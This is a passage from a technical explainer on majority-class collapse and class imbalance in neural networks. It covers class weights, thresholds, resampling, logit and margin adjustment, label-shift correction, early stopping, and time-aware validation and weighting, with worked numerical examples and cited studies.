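A network without any signal then stops favouring A, but it still can't tell the two classes apart. All its scores are close to 0.5, so tiny differences decide the label. If each B counts 1.4 times as much as each A, the best constant probability of A is 0.517, and every record is labelled A. Raising the weight to 1.6 lowers that probability to 0.484 and switches every label to B, but balanced accuracy stays at 0.5.

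### Getting the same labels from a lower threshold

For the bell-curve measurement with means 0.2 apart, equal weighting treats a missed B as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. As before, the threshold for B falls to 0.1 and accuracy drops to 54%. Accuracy is the same for both classes, but only 44% of the records that the network labels B are B's, compared with 40% if labels were assigned at random. The change is worthwhile only if a missed B is at least 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

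If a network fits the weighted loss as well as possible, the weights add ln 1.5, or 0.405, to the log-odds of B for every record. Lowering the probability threshold of an unweighted network from 0.5 to 0.4 would then produce the same labels as the weights do. Adding a constant doesn't change the order of the records, so the AUC stays at 0.56.

Experiments mostly agree with this. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes work by Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) on logistic regression and three kinds of resampling. Resampling changes how often each class appears in training. One kind was SMOTE, which creates artificial minority records by interpolating between real ones. None of the three raised the AUC, and a new threshold improved the balance between the two kinds of error just as much as they did. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) re-examined published clinical prediction tasks and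 found that resampling did not improve the AUC for most of them.

The benefit also depends on the model and the degree of imbalance. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) compared threshold tuning with SMOTE on 45 tasks. On average, threshold tuning raised F1 by 0.059 and SMOTE raised it by 0.076, but SMOTE added 0.170 for a small neural network and only 0.005 for logistic regression. Threshold tuning helped most when there were 15 to 40 majority records per minority record. With fewer than five, it lowered F1 by 0.009. The running example has a ratio of 1.5, so tuning the threshold may not improve F1, and choosing a threshold from a few dozen records adds noise.

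How much a new threshold can help depends on how well the network ranks the examples. Some of Marchisio and colleagues' market networks always predicted one class but had AUCs of about 0.57. If the scores for each class were normally distributed with equal variance, the best threshold would raise balanced accuracy from 0.50 to about 0.55. With an AUC of 0.528, the average for the best configuration in the retest, balanced accuracy would reach only 0.52.

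### Why weights fade when a network fits everything

Class weights can also lose their effect when large networks are trained for a long time. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, and trained for 1,000 epochs. The weights strongly affected how many test photographs the networks labelled "dog" early in training, but this effect had disappeared by the end.

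The networks also agreed about individual photographs. On average, 82% of the weightings gave a test photograph the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random seed. (The first figure uses majority votes over nine seeds, which smooths out some of the disagreement.)

A simple case shows why this happens. Suppose the A closest to the boundary has a measurement of 0, the closest B has a measurement of 1, and the network's log-odds of B are k(x − b). Here *b* is the position of the boundary and *k* is the steepness of the scores. When a prediction is confident and correct, its loss is approximately *e* to the power of minus its distance from zero log-odds. If each B counts ω times as much as each A, the two records' pulls on the boundary balance when

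exp(−kb) = ω exp(−k(1 − b)), or b = 1/2 − ln ω / (2k)

Once the network classifies every training record correctly, making the scores steeper always lowers the loss, so the steepness *k* keeps growing. With a weight of 256, the boundary is at about 0.22 when *k* is 10, 0.47 when *k* is 100 and 0.497 when *k* is 1,000. The boundary ends up halfway between the two records, where it would have been without weights.

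Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain the result by noting that giving a record a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies don't change which boundary is farthest from the nearest records. They attribute the problem to the exponential shape of the loss and propose a loss that falls more slowly, as a power of the margin. If the loss in the example were one divided by the margin, a weight of 256 would keep the boundary at 0.06 however steep the scores became. In experiments, neural networks trained with their loss were up to 9% more accurate than those trained with weighted cross-entropy.

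Some kinds of regularisation can also preserve the effect of class weights. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, the simple form of weight decay described earlier, restored some of the effect, but dropout did not. Going by the formula, the reason may be that an L2 penalty stops *k* from growing, whereas dropout doesn't penalise steep scores. The strength of the penalty therefore partly determines how much the class weights matter.

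Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment with weights of up to 128:1. The weights' effect had disappeared by about epoch 230. Networks that Vo trained on unbalanced sets of photographs, with ratios of up to 16:1, favoured the larger class, and neither weights alone nor weights with an L2 penalty corrected this. Weights did help on simple two-dimensional data with a ratio of 10:1, both for logistic regression and for a small network. Each photograph experiment used only three seeds, but the main result matches the original.

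The effect of class weights fades slowly. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT with extreme weights, the share of each label in its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle, while people usually fine-tune it for three or four. Weights can still affect a network that has collapsed to the majority class, because it hasn't fitted its minority training records. They stop mattering once a network has memorised all 200 records, but that network's problem isn't collapse to the majority class.

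### Why weights help early in training

Weights also change the order in which a network learns, which a new threshold can't do. If the network starts from equal probabilities, inverse-frequency weights make the contributions of the 120 A's and the 80 B's to the output bias gradient cancel, so the usual early move towards A doesn't happen. Per-class gradient normalisation has a similar effect.

With more than two classes, weights also affect how soon the network can tell small classes apart. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, by Zhao and Thrampoulidis, measured this on the set of 220 digit images described earlier, with two classes of 100 and two of 10. Without weights, the network could distinguish the two large classes by step 40, large classes from small ones by step 150, and the two small classes only at step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it made balanced progress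 on all the classes by step 70.

To explain the order, Zhao and Thrampoulidis analyse a two-layer linear network with squared error, in which each example's features are learned directly. As in the linear networks described earlier, the time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its singular value. The table below shows the proportions between the singular values when the large classes have *R* times as many examples as the small ones. The last two columns give learning times for *R* = 10, relative to the fastest distinction in each column.

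| Distinction | Singular value | Time without weights | Time with square-root weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large class from the other | √R = 3.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Large classes from small ones | √((R + 1)/2) = 2.35 | 1.35 | 1.13 |
| One small class from the other | 1 | 3.16 | 1.00 |

The weights in the last column are inversely proportional to the square root of the class frequency. A class with ten times as many examples has a singular value √10 times as large, so the network learns it √10 times as fast. A weight multiplies the learning speed, so weighting the smaller class √10 times as heavily cancels the difference. Distinctions between large and small classes still take longer to learn, but at most 41% longer, whatever the imbalance. Without weights, the slowest distinction takes √R times as long as the fastest.

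The model correctly predicts that the network separates the large classes from each other before it separates them from the small ones, but it underestimates the delay. It predicts that the second step takes 1.35 times as long as the first, and in the real network it took nearly four times as long. The model also implies that full inverse-frequency weights overcorrect, so the network would learn the small classes first. In the digit experiment with those weights, the classes improved at about the same pace. The difficulty of the digits also matters. When 0 and 1 were the small classes and 2 and 3 the large ones, the weighted network classified the small classes correctly from the start.

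In the model, all of this benefit is temporary. Weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution, so weights help only if training stops at a suitable point. With two classes there is only one distinction to learn, so this kind of delay does not occur in the model. In the running example, the early benefit of weights has to come from the balanced gradients instead.

### Other ways to favour the smaller class

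Several alternatives to weights also favour the smaller class. In the table, N_c is the number of training records in class *c*, π_c is that class's share of all training records, z_c is its logit, *y* is the true class, and τ and δ are settings the user chooses.

| Method | Formula or procedure | What it changes | Effect once the network fits every training record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversampling | Repeat minority records | How often each record appears | Fades |
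| Undersampling | Discard majority records | Which records shape the boundary | Lasts |
| Logit adjustment in training | Use z_c + τ ln N_c in the loss | The logits that minimise the loss | Fades |
| Logit adjustment after training | Use z_c − τ ln π_c to predict | The decision threshold | Lasts, but may be too small to matter |
| Margin adjustment | Loss of ln Σ exp((z_c − z_y)/δ_y) | Each class's distance from the boundary | Lasts |
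| Last-layer retraining | Retrain only the output layer, with weights | The use of the features, not the features themselves | Lasts if the layer can't fit every record |

#### Resampling

Undersampling discards information. Cutting the 120 A's to 80 raises the standard error of the difference between the class means only modestly, from 0.144 to 0.158. With 190 A's and 10 B's, undersampling leaves 20 records and raises the standard error from 0.32 to 0.45. *CLIMB* (2025), a benchmark of 73 tabular datasets, found that undersampling noticeably lowered F1 even when the imbalance was mild.

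Oversampling keeps every record but adds no new information. *A Tale of Two Classes* (2025) tested undersampling and oversampling on photographs of plants, insects and animals in which the minority class made up 1% of the images. Undersampling left only 188 to 249 images, spread over at least 80 species, and oversampling repeated the minority images until the network overfitted. Both methods did worse than weighted cross-entropy.

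Yet discarding majority-class records can help a network that fits every training record. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, derive approximate error rates for linear classifiers with enough features to do so. For 10 B's and 190 A's, with a signal strength of 1 and no bias terms, their formulas give an error rate of 24% on the B's. Discarding 180 A's lowers it to 1.3%, because the sum of the A's features, including their noise, otherwise dominates the classifier. Keeping all the records and using a well-tuned margin adjustment lowers the rate further, to about 0.1%.

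#### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment after training works like a threshold change and applies to any number of classes. In the running example with τ = 1, it subtracts ln 0.6 from A's logit and ln 0.4 from B's, which raises the log-odds of B by 0.405. This is equivalent to lowering B's threshold to 0.4. If the network has memorised its training records and produces log-odds of 20 or −20, adding 0.405 changes no labels.

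Huang and colleagues added the logarithms during training for data that arrive in a stream. In theory, τ = 1 is the right choice with unlimited data. Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, tested other values on finite image datasets and found that a value other than 1 gave the best average recall on most of them. For networks that train until they fit all their training data, the added terms eventually become negligible compared with the logits, as ln ω does in the boundary formula.

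#### Changing the margins

The effect of margin adjustment lasts because the method divides the logits instead of adding to them. In the example with one A at 0 and one B at 1, setting δ to 1 for A and 1.5 for B moves the boundary to 0.4, and it stays there as *k* grows.

*On the Implicit Geometry of Cross-Entropy Parameterizations for Label-Imbalanced Data* (Behnia, Kini and colleagues, 2023) reports the difference in trained networks. With an imbalance ratio of 10, the output weights for the large classes were about 2.8 times as long as those for the small classes. Class weights and additive adjustments barely changed this length ratio, while multiplicative adjustments could bring it to 1.

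A related method, class-dependent temperature, divides each logit by its own class's δ instead of dividing the whole difference by the true class's δ. Mor and Carmon show that this method has no effect on the final linear classifier when there are only two classes. They also find that logit adjustment after training does better when all the classes are equally easy to recognise or the larger classes are easier, and that margin adjustment may do better otherwise. All these results assume that the network should fit its training records perfectly, which is a poor goal for 200 records with weak measurements.

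#### Retraining the last layer

Retraining only the last layer keeps the class weights from losing their effect, because the model being trained is smaller. An output layer with fewer inputs than there are records often can't classify every record correctly, so the class weights still determine which mistakes it makes.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive the weight that equalises the error rates of two classes in this case, for bell-shaped features and squared error. If the minority's share is π, the majority's share is 1 − π, and *d* is the number of features divided by the number of records, the minority's weight should be

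(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × d/(2π − d)

The first term is the imbalance ratio, and the second is the extra weight needed when the sample is small. For 200 records and 5 features, the weight is 1.52, close to the usual 1.5. For the latest 50 records and 20 features, it is 2. With 40 or more features, no weight can equalise the error rates.

Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula on photographs of planes and trucks, 9% of which showed planes. They counted only the two directions in which the features varied appreciably. With 20 photographs for retraining, the formula gives a weight of about 21 instead of the usual 10. The larger weight produced a more balanced classifier, but the results were noisy because 20 photographs include only one or two planes. The method can't help a network whose hidden features are constant.

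### When ordinary tuning works as well

Many comparisons give the special method more tuning than the ordinary one. *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) gave every method the same carefully tuned recipe, which included small batches, altered copies of the images, and label smoothing, which replaces the target of 1 for the true class with a slightly lower number. The table shows accuracy on balanced test sets when the largest training class was 100 times the size of the smallest.

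| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 84.9% | 47.7% |
| Class reweighting | 81.8% | 42.1% |
| Resampling | 82.1% | 42.8% |
| LDAM, a loss with larger margins for rare classes | 84.9% | 47.2% |
| Best combination of methods | 86.0% | 48.9% |

Ordinary training matched or beat most of the specialised methods, and plain reweighting made the results worse. The networks fitted all their training data under ordinary training, so the differences came from how well they handled new images. Small batches helped most when the imbalance was severe, even though many of them contained no minority images. This result concerns accuracy at the end of training rather than the early drop, so it is consistent with the finding that small batches give noisy minority gradients.

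Later results are more mixed. Dong and Zhong (2026), in *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, trained three pretrained networks to identify cell types from gene activity, using six losses and three datasets. The best loss improved macro F1 over ordinary cross-entropy by 9.9% on one dataset but only 0.9% on another. They used default settings for every loss, so the comparison doesn't show whether tuning would have closed the gap.

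The gains were largest for the classes with the fewest training examples, with a correlation of −0.77 across 19 rare classes. The number of examples predicted the gain better than the class's share of the data did. Dong and Zhong define the gain as the best of six scores minus the score for cross-entropy, which is one of the six, so the gain can't be negative. It will also tend to be larger for classes with noisier scores, which are often the smallest classes. Part of the correlation may therefore come from this definition.

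Four other rare classes had F1 scores near zero under every loss. Logit adjustment found more of the rare cells than ordinary training but had the lowest precision of the six losses. A simple threshold change would also raise recall and lower precision. Weighting the classes by a measure of how much distinct information their examples contain improved both precision and recall.

Class weights don't always have their intended effect. In one comparison in *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification* (2026), reweighting lowered the AUC of logistic regression from 0.941 to 0.924 and the share of positive cases it found from 60% to 51%.

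### Correcting for new class frequencies

Under label shift, the probabilities themselves need correcting, and this doesn't require retraining. By Bayes' rule, the old probability of class *y* is proportional to p(x|y) P_old(y), and the new one is proportional to p(x|y) P_new(y). Label shift leaves p(x|y) unchanged, so dividing the old probability by the old frequency and multiplying by the new one gives the right proportions. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the full formula, which rescales the results to add up to 1:

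P_new(y|x) = P_old(y|x) r_y / Σ P_old(c|x) r_c, where r_c = P_new(c)/P_old(c)

With two classes, this multiplies the odds of B by a constant. If B rises from 40% to 60% of records, the constant is 1.5/0.667, or 2.25. A record with an old probability of 0.35 for B has odds of 0.54, which become 1.21. Its new probability is 0.55, so its label changes to B. For the bell-curve measurements, the correction raises the old rule's accuracy to the best possible.

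If a network's output is constant, the formula raises its probability for B from 0.4 to 0.6 on every record. The network then always predicts B, the new majority class, and is 60% accurate again, but its predictions still don't depend on the record.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, in which health authorities might know the new frequency. Otherwise, the user has to estimate it, possibly from unlabelled records. One standard method starts with a guess, corrects every prediction using that guess, takes the average corrected probability as the next guess and repeats until the guess stops changing. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) reports that this method works very well, provided the user first calibrates the network by adjusting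 its probabilities to match observed frequencies.

The estimated share of B's is nearly useless when the classes barely differ. With a difference of 0.2 between the means, 54% of B's and 46% of A's lie above the midpoint. An estimate based on how many of 200 new records lie above the midpoint then has a standard error of 44 percentage points. With a difference of 2.0, the standard error is 5 points. Counting the labels of 200 new records, if available, gives a standard error of 3.5 points in either case. When the model's output is constant, the repeated correction returns its starting guess.

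*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that the ratio r_c can also serve as a class weight for retraining, but Byrd and Lipton found that the benefit of such weights under label shift faded with training. Correcting the outputs after training avoids that problem but does not remove errors in the original scores. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that the correction only adds a constant to the log-odds, so their error stays the same size.

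### When the correction makes matters worse

The formula fails if the relation between measurements and labels has changed. In the example where the meaning of a yes/no answer reverses, a network trained on the first 100 records gives B a probability of 0.16 after a "yes" and 0.64 after a "no". In the last 100 records, the true probabilities are reversed. The class frequencies are still 60% and 40%, so the correction multiplies each probability by 1 and the network's accuracy stays at 26%.

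A change in the mix of inputs can make the estimate wrong. In the first yes/no example, "no" was the answer for 50% of A's and 40% of B's, and 35% of the "no" records were B's. If all the new records have a "no" and the relation of label to answer hasn't changed, the network's probability of 0.35 for B is exactly right. But a method that assumes label shift attributes the lack of "yes" answers to a change in class frequencies. Since "no" is more common among A's, the method estimates that there are no B's and lowers the correct probability of 0.35 to zero.

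### What weights do to the probabilities

The same formula shows how weights distort probabilities. A network trained with balanced weights outputs the probabilities that would be correct if both classes were equally common. In the running example, a record with a true probability of 0.4 of being a B gets 0.5. If only 5% of records were B's, a record with a true probability of 0.05 would get 0.5.

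This distortion can cause a second collapse if someone corrects for the imbalance twice. Suppose a user trains a network with balanced weights and also lowers the threshold to 0.4. For the measurement with a difference of 0.2, the network almost always predicted A before these corrections. It now predicts B whenever *x* is above −1.93, which is true for about 98% of records.

If the distortion is a constant shift in the log-odds, the formula for new class frequencies can undo it. But *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* cites simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025) in which recalibration could not always repair models trained on resampled data. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), which tested combinations of decision trees, found that a simple recalibration on held-out records approximately restored the probabilities. The damage before recalibration was greatest when the imbalance was most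 severe. Recalibration also needs its own held-out records, which are scarce in a dataset of only 200.

Large weights also make training depend on very few records. This effect is commonly measured by the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 120 A's and 80 B's with balanced weights, it is 192, close to the actual 200. For 190 A's and 10 B's, each B has a weight of 10 and each A a weight of 0.53, and the effective sample size is 38. Each B then accounts for 5% of the total weight instead of 0.5%, so one mislabelled or unusual B can move the boundary ten times as far as it could without weights.

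## When to stop training and which data to validate on

A new threshold helps only if the network's scores contain information, and that can depend on when training stopped. Most practitioners decide this with early stopping. They hold back some labelled records as a validation set, train on the rest, and follow four steps:

1. After each epoch, calculate the network's score on the validation set, usually its loss.
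2. If the score is the best so far, save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.
3. If the score hasn't improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience, stop training.
4. Restore the saved checkpoint.

Early stopping limits memorisation. A network that starts to fit noise does worse on the validation records, so the procedure goes back to an earlier version. But networks learn the class frequencies first, so the procedure can also go back to a version that has learned only those. The linear network described earlier learned the class frequencies thousands of steps before it learned to use the weakest measurement. For hundreds of those steps, the loss barely improved, and noise in a small validation set can hide such a small improvement. With a patience of 200 steps, training could easily end during that period.

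### How validation loss can favour a constant

The risk is greater when the class frequencies change. Suppose a network trains on 160 records, of which 60% are A's, and the validation set is the next 40 records, of which only 18 (45%) are A's. One checkpoint gives every record a probability of 0.6 for A. A later checkpoint labels 20 records A and 20 records B, always with 80% confidence, and gets 10 of the A labels and 12 of the B labels right. The losses are

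constant: −0.45 ln 0.6 − 0.55 ln 0.4 = 0.734

later checkpoint: −0.55 ln 0.8 − 0.45 ln 0.2 = 0.847

Early stopping on validation loss keeps the checkpoint that makes a constant prediction, which is 45% accurate, and discards the one that is 55% accurate. An untrained network that gave each class a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.693, lower than that of either checkpoint. The validation loss therefore rises while the network learns the class frequencies in the training set, and a short patience could end training before it learns anything more.

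The later checkpoint has a high loss because it is far too confident. Overconfidence is easy to correct after training, but no correction can make a constant output informative. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) separates these faults by dividing the loss into two parts. Refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible adjustment of the scores, and calibration error is the part that the adjustment removes. The paper shows that the two parts are usually lowest at different times in training, so the checkpoint with the lowest total loss is a compromise between them.

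They propose adjusting the scores with temperature scaling after every epoch and using the adjusted validation loss to decide when to stop. Temperature scaling multiplies all the log-odds by one number, chosen to minimize the validation loss. In the example, it reduces the later checkpoint's confidence from 80% to 55%. For the constant prediction, the best multiplier is zero, which gives both classes a probability of 0.5. Berta and colleagues note that unbalanced data also need an intercept, a number added to all the log-odds.

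The table compares the two checkpoints on several measures. The last column gives the standard error of the difference between them.

| Validation measure | Constant | Later checkpoint | Better | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.734 | 0.847 | Constant | 0.113 |
| Accuracy | 45% | 55% | Later | 11 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.55 | Later | 0.08 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.55 | Later | 0.08 |
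| Loss after temperature scaling | 0.693 | 0.688 | Later | 0.016 |
| The same, with an intercept | 0.688 | 0.683 | Later | 0.016 |

Every measure except the unadjusted loss is better at the later checkpoint, but no difference is much larger than its standard error. The gap in balanced accuracy would reach two standard errors only with about 400 validation records.

The adjusted loss is also unreliable in small samples. Fitting the multiplier to the same 40 records would lower the loss by about 0.006 on average even if the scores were useless, which is more than the 0.005 improvement seen here. Berta and colleagues found no harm from fitting and scoring on the same records, but they checked this on datasets with at least 10,000 records.

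Their experiments on tabular data showed the same pattern of timing as the example. On average, training stopped earliest when the criterion was ordinary loss, late when it was accuracy, and in between when it was AUC. Stopping on the adjusted loss lowered the final test loss on most of the larger datasets. The advantage became clear only at about 10,000 records, 1,600 of them used for validation, and results on smaller datasets were very noisy.

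Balanced accuracy and AUC are also biased toward varied predictions. A model that always predicts the same class never scores above 0.5, while random guesses do about half the time. With 40 validation records, the best of 20 independent random checkpoints would have an average balanced accuracy of 0.65. The effect is smaller for real checkpoints from one run because they resemble each other, but stopping on these measures will still usually select a checkpoint with varied predictions, even if the data contain no signal to learn.

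### Whether to train or validate on the newest records

The usual advice for data that change over time is to train on the oldest records, validate on newer ones and test on the newest. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that this can leave the most useful data out of training. They used eight datasets of 28,000 to 424,000 records, with tasks such as predicting loan defaults, house prices and delivery times. The test set was always the newest data, and they varied only how the earlier records were split between training and validation.

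To separate two possible causes, they changed one at a time for three kinds of network:

- Training lag is the gap in time between the training records and the test records. With the same validation and test sets, training on more recent records improved performance by 1.62% on average.
- Validation bias arises when the validation records are closer in time to the training records than the test records are. With the same training and test sets, making the two gaps more alike improved performance by 0.59%.

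These percentages are relative changes in AUC for classification and in prediction error for regression. The results varied widely between datasets. For one of the networks, the two changes together gave an average improvement of 2.09%, but about nine-tenths of it came from the datasets on house prices and the use of shopping offers. The result was slightly worse on three of the eight datasets.

Cai and Ye then compared the usual temporal split with a random one, which divides the earlier records without regard to date. Across 11 methods, the random split was better by an average of 2.17%, because it lets the network train on some of the newest records. But the standard deviation of its results was also 154% higher on average. Part of that increase arose because the random results covered three different splits as well as different seeds, while there is only one way to make the temporal split.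 The variation would still matter to someone who draws a single random split.

The proposed split reverses the usual order by training on the newest records before the test period and validating on the oldest ones, with a similar gap in time on each side. Its average improvement, 2.18%, matched the random split's, and it raised the standard deviation by only 17%.

Validating on records from before the training period works only if the data changes about as much going back in time as going forward. Cai and Ye tested this by moving the validation set from after the training records to before them, which lowered performance by 0.91% on average. They found the assumption least reliable on the two datasets whose records were most unevenly spread over time.

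A one-way change can make early stopping fail completely. In the earlier example, where the meaning of a yes/no answer reverses after record 100, suppose the network validates on records 1–40 and trains on the other 160. Most of the training records follow the new relation, so the network's scores lean toward it. Their AUC is 0.25 on the validation records but 0.75 on new records that follow the new relation. Early stopping would therefore select a constant prediction over scores that would be more useful on new records.

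One of the datasets, on loan defaults, is relevant to majority-class collapse because its classes were severely unbalanced. A plain network had an AUC of 0.473 with the usual split and 0.551 with the proposed one. A network that encoded its numerical inputs differently reached about 0.82 on the same data, so the encoding mattered much more than the split. Cai and Ye selected checkpoints by AUC or prediction error and didn't count predicted labels, so their results don't show how often either split produces a network that predicts the same class for every input.

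Newer results favour validation on later data when the training set is very large. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) varied the training set from 10,000 records to about ten million. Models were tuned and stopped using validation records either from the training period or from conditions closer to the test. With validation from the training period, adding data sometimes improved performance on that period but worsened it on the shifted test set. This began at around a million records and was stronger in neural networks than in decision trees. With validation closer to the test conditions, performance generally held steady or improved as data was added.

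Cai and Ye study how to divide a fixed set of records, so any recent records they use for validation are unavailable for training. Rubachev and colleagues keep the training data the same and change only the validation records. Recent records are valuable for both training and validation, but a small dataset may not have enough for both. Rubachev and colleagues also found that performance on the two kinds of test mostly improved together with smaller training sets, which suggests that recent training data may matter more at those sizes. But their smallest training set was 50 times as large as the one in the running example.

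### When neighbouring records give away the answer

The main objection to random splits is leakage, in which information from the validation set reaches the training set. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) warns that randomly splitting overlapping time windows can put nearly identical samples in both sets.

Suppose the label is whether a price will rise over the next five days, and the daily changes are independent and unpredictable. The labels of neighbouring days share four of their five daily changes, so they agree about 80% of the time. If a random 20% of days go into the validation set, about 96% of those days have at least one neighbour in the training set. A network that recognises neighbouring days, perhaps from slowly changing measurements, can copy their labels and score about 80% on validation, but it would be right half the time on future days. Early stopping based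 on this validation set would therefore favour memorisation, which it is meant to limit.

Experiments confirm that leakage distorts the measured error, but the size of the effect varies. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) trained LSTMs on sequence windows made before the data were split. In one setting with seven-step windows, leakage lowered the measured error from 1.76 to 1.63, about 7%. Ten-fold cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of the data in turn, was especially vulnerable.

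Testing forward in time usually means training on less data in the early rounds, which lowers performance even without leakage. To control for this, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compares forward testing with random splits that have the same training sizes. On currency data, the results of the two methods agreed, so time order alone doesn't create leakage. Leakage requires something that a model can carry over from one record to its neighbours.

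Leakage can't explain the gains that Cai and Ye report, because their test records came after all the others. It could only have led them to choose a worse checkpoint, and on their datasets the benefit of recent training data outweighed any such harm. With strongly overlapping labels, the harm could easily exceed the benefit. Random selection is harder to defend for test data than for validation data. *Beyond IID* (2026) argues that test data should resemble the data the model will be used on, and that a random split overestimates the performance of models that exploit temporal leakage.

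*bioLeak* (2026) recommends splitting the data chronologically and, in some cases, leaving a gap between the training and evaluation periods. For the five-day label, leaving out the last four days before the validation period removes the overlap. Anything calculated from the data, such as the averages used to standardise the measurements, should be calculated from the training records only.

### Validating forward in time more than once

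A single validation period may be unusual, so forecasters often use several. They train on the records up to some date, validate on the period just after it, then move the date forward and repeat. According to *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), this is widely regarded as best practice. An example in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) uses loans issued from 2010 to 2018. Each year's model trains only on the previous three years, so the 2015 model trains on loans from 2012 to 2014.

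With 200 records, a network could train on the first 80, 110 and 140 records in turn, validate on the 30 records after each, and keep the last 30 for the final test. If 60% of the records are A's, the standard error of balanced accuracy for random guesses is 0.093 on 30 validation records and 0.054 on all 90. The standard error falls somewhat less if neighbouring records are dependent.

Repeated validation also lets the newest records before the test period be used for both validation and training. The user can find the number of updates that worked best on average across the rounds, then train a new network for that many updates on all the records before the test period, instead of keeping a checkpoint from one round. Counting updates instead of epochs matters because an epoch contains more updates as the training set grows, and some BERT runs failed because they were trained for too few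 updates.

The results are easiest to read in a grid like the one in *Drift Happens*, where each row is a last training period and each column is a test period. Entries on the diagonal are scores on held-out records from the last training period, and entries to the right of it are scores on later periods. If AUC is 0.65 on the diagonal and falls steadily to the right, the network has learned something that goes out of date. If AUC is 0.5 on the diagonal too, drift after training can't be the main problem.

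### How far back the data should go

Adding older records to the validation set reduces sampling noise, but those records may describe a process that no longer exists. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) analyses this trade-off. Suppose a model's accuracy changes by 0.1 percentage points with each new record. If its current accuracy is estimated from the latest *k* records, the bias can reach about 0.1*k* points, and the standard error is about 50/√*k* points. Their sum is lowest when *k* is about 40. If accuracy changes ten times more slowly, the best *k* is about 180.

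The speed of change is usually unknown, so Han and colleagues estimate the best window from the data. Their method compares the average over each window with the averages over shorter, more recent ones. If the averages differ by more than noise would explain, the method treats the longer window as out of date. To choose between two models, it applies the same test to the difference in their losses.

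The best window varied widely between datasets. For apartment prices in Dubai, which changed abruptly, choosing models on the last four months of data gave an average squared error of 0.069, versus 0.095 with a window of up to 256 months. For the share of machine-learning preprints that mentioned deep learning, which drifted slowly, the best fixed window was 64 weeks and the worst was one week. The adaptive method came close to the best window for apartment prices, with an error of 0.071, and did moderately worse than the best window for preprints. On both datasets it did much better than the worst window.

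*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* presents a method for estimating the latest value of a series without a fixed window. The method uses a wavelet transform to split the series into patterns at different time scales, removes those small enough to be noise, and rebuilds the latest value from the rest. It can use old data that follow a regular trend, which a simple average would blur.

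#### Giving old records less weight

A window gives each record either full weight or none. The alternative is to reduce each record's weight in the training loss gradually as it ages. With exponential weights, a record's weight halves each time a fixed number of new records, called the half-life, arrives.

In the example where the yes/no answer reverses after record 100, weighting all records equally cancels out the relation. With a half-life of 50 records, the last 100 records carry 80% of the total weight. B's then make up 54% of the weight among "yes" records and 26% among "no" records. The best rule therefore predicts B after a "yes", and is 74% accurate on records like the latest ones.

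A shorter half-life makes the estimates noisier. In the running example, a half-life of 50 records reduces the effective sample size from 200 to about 127 and raises the standard error of the difference between the class means from 0.144 to about 0.18. A half-life of 20 reduces the effective sample size to about 58 and raises the standard error to about 0.27. Since the true difference in the weakest example is only 0.2, the noise from a short half-life could hide it.

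Age weights also change which class a collapsed network predicts. In the earlier dataset where A's become the minority halfway through, a half-life of 50 lowers A's share of the total weight from 60% to 48%, so a network that learned only the weighted frequencies would always predict B instead of A.

Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, show when each common choice is best, assuming that the distribution changes through many small random disturbances. Equal weights are best when sampling noise matters much more than drift. When drift matters much more, the best weights favour either the latest period alone or an exponential decay, depending on how the disturbances persist, plus a small equal share for every period. Their method, RIDER, mixes the three:

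weight of the period k steps back = α₁/K + α₂ × [1 if k = 1, otherwise 0] + α₃ θ^(k−1)/S

where *K* is the number of periods, *S* makes the exponential part add up to 1, and the three α's also add up to 1. Cross-validation chooses the α's and the rate of decay θ.

They tested it on yearbook portraits, with training data from before 1970 and test data from after. Retraining the last layer with these weights improved average accuracy for 10 of 11 methods and lowered it by 0.2 points for the other. With ordinary training, accuracy rose from 80.9% to 84.0%. The networks used for comparison had not had their last layer retrained, so some of the gain may come from the retraining rather than the weights.

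A second test is closer to small, changing datasets. Jeong and colleagues refitted linear models of stock market volatility every week, with only four or five records per week and four measurements. In this test, they estimated their weights separately for each week. Across 15 market indices, these weights beat both equal weights and a window of the last ten weeks, but did no better than ordinary exponential weights. Exponential weights are simpler, so they are a reasonable first choice for a small dataset.

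#### Adjusting for time inside the network

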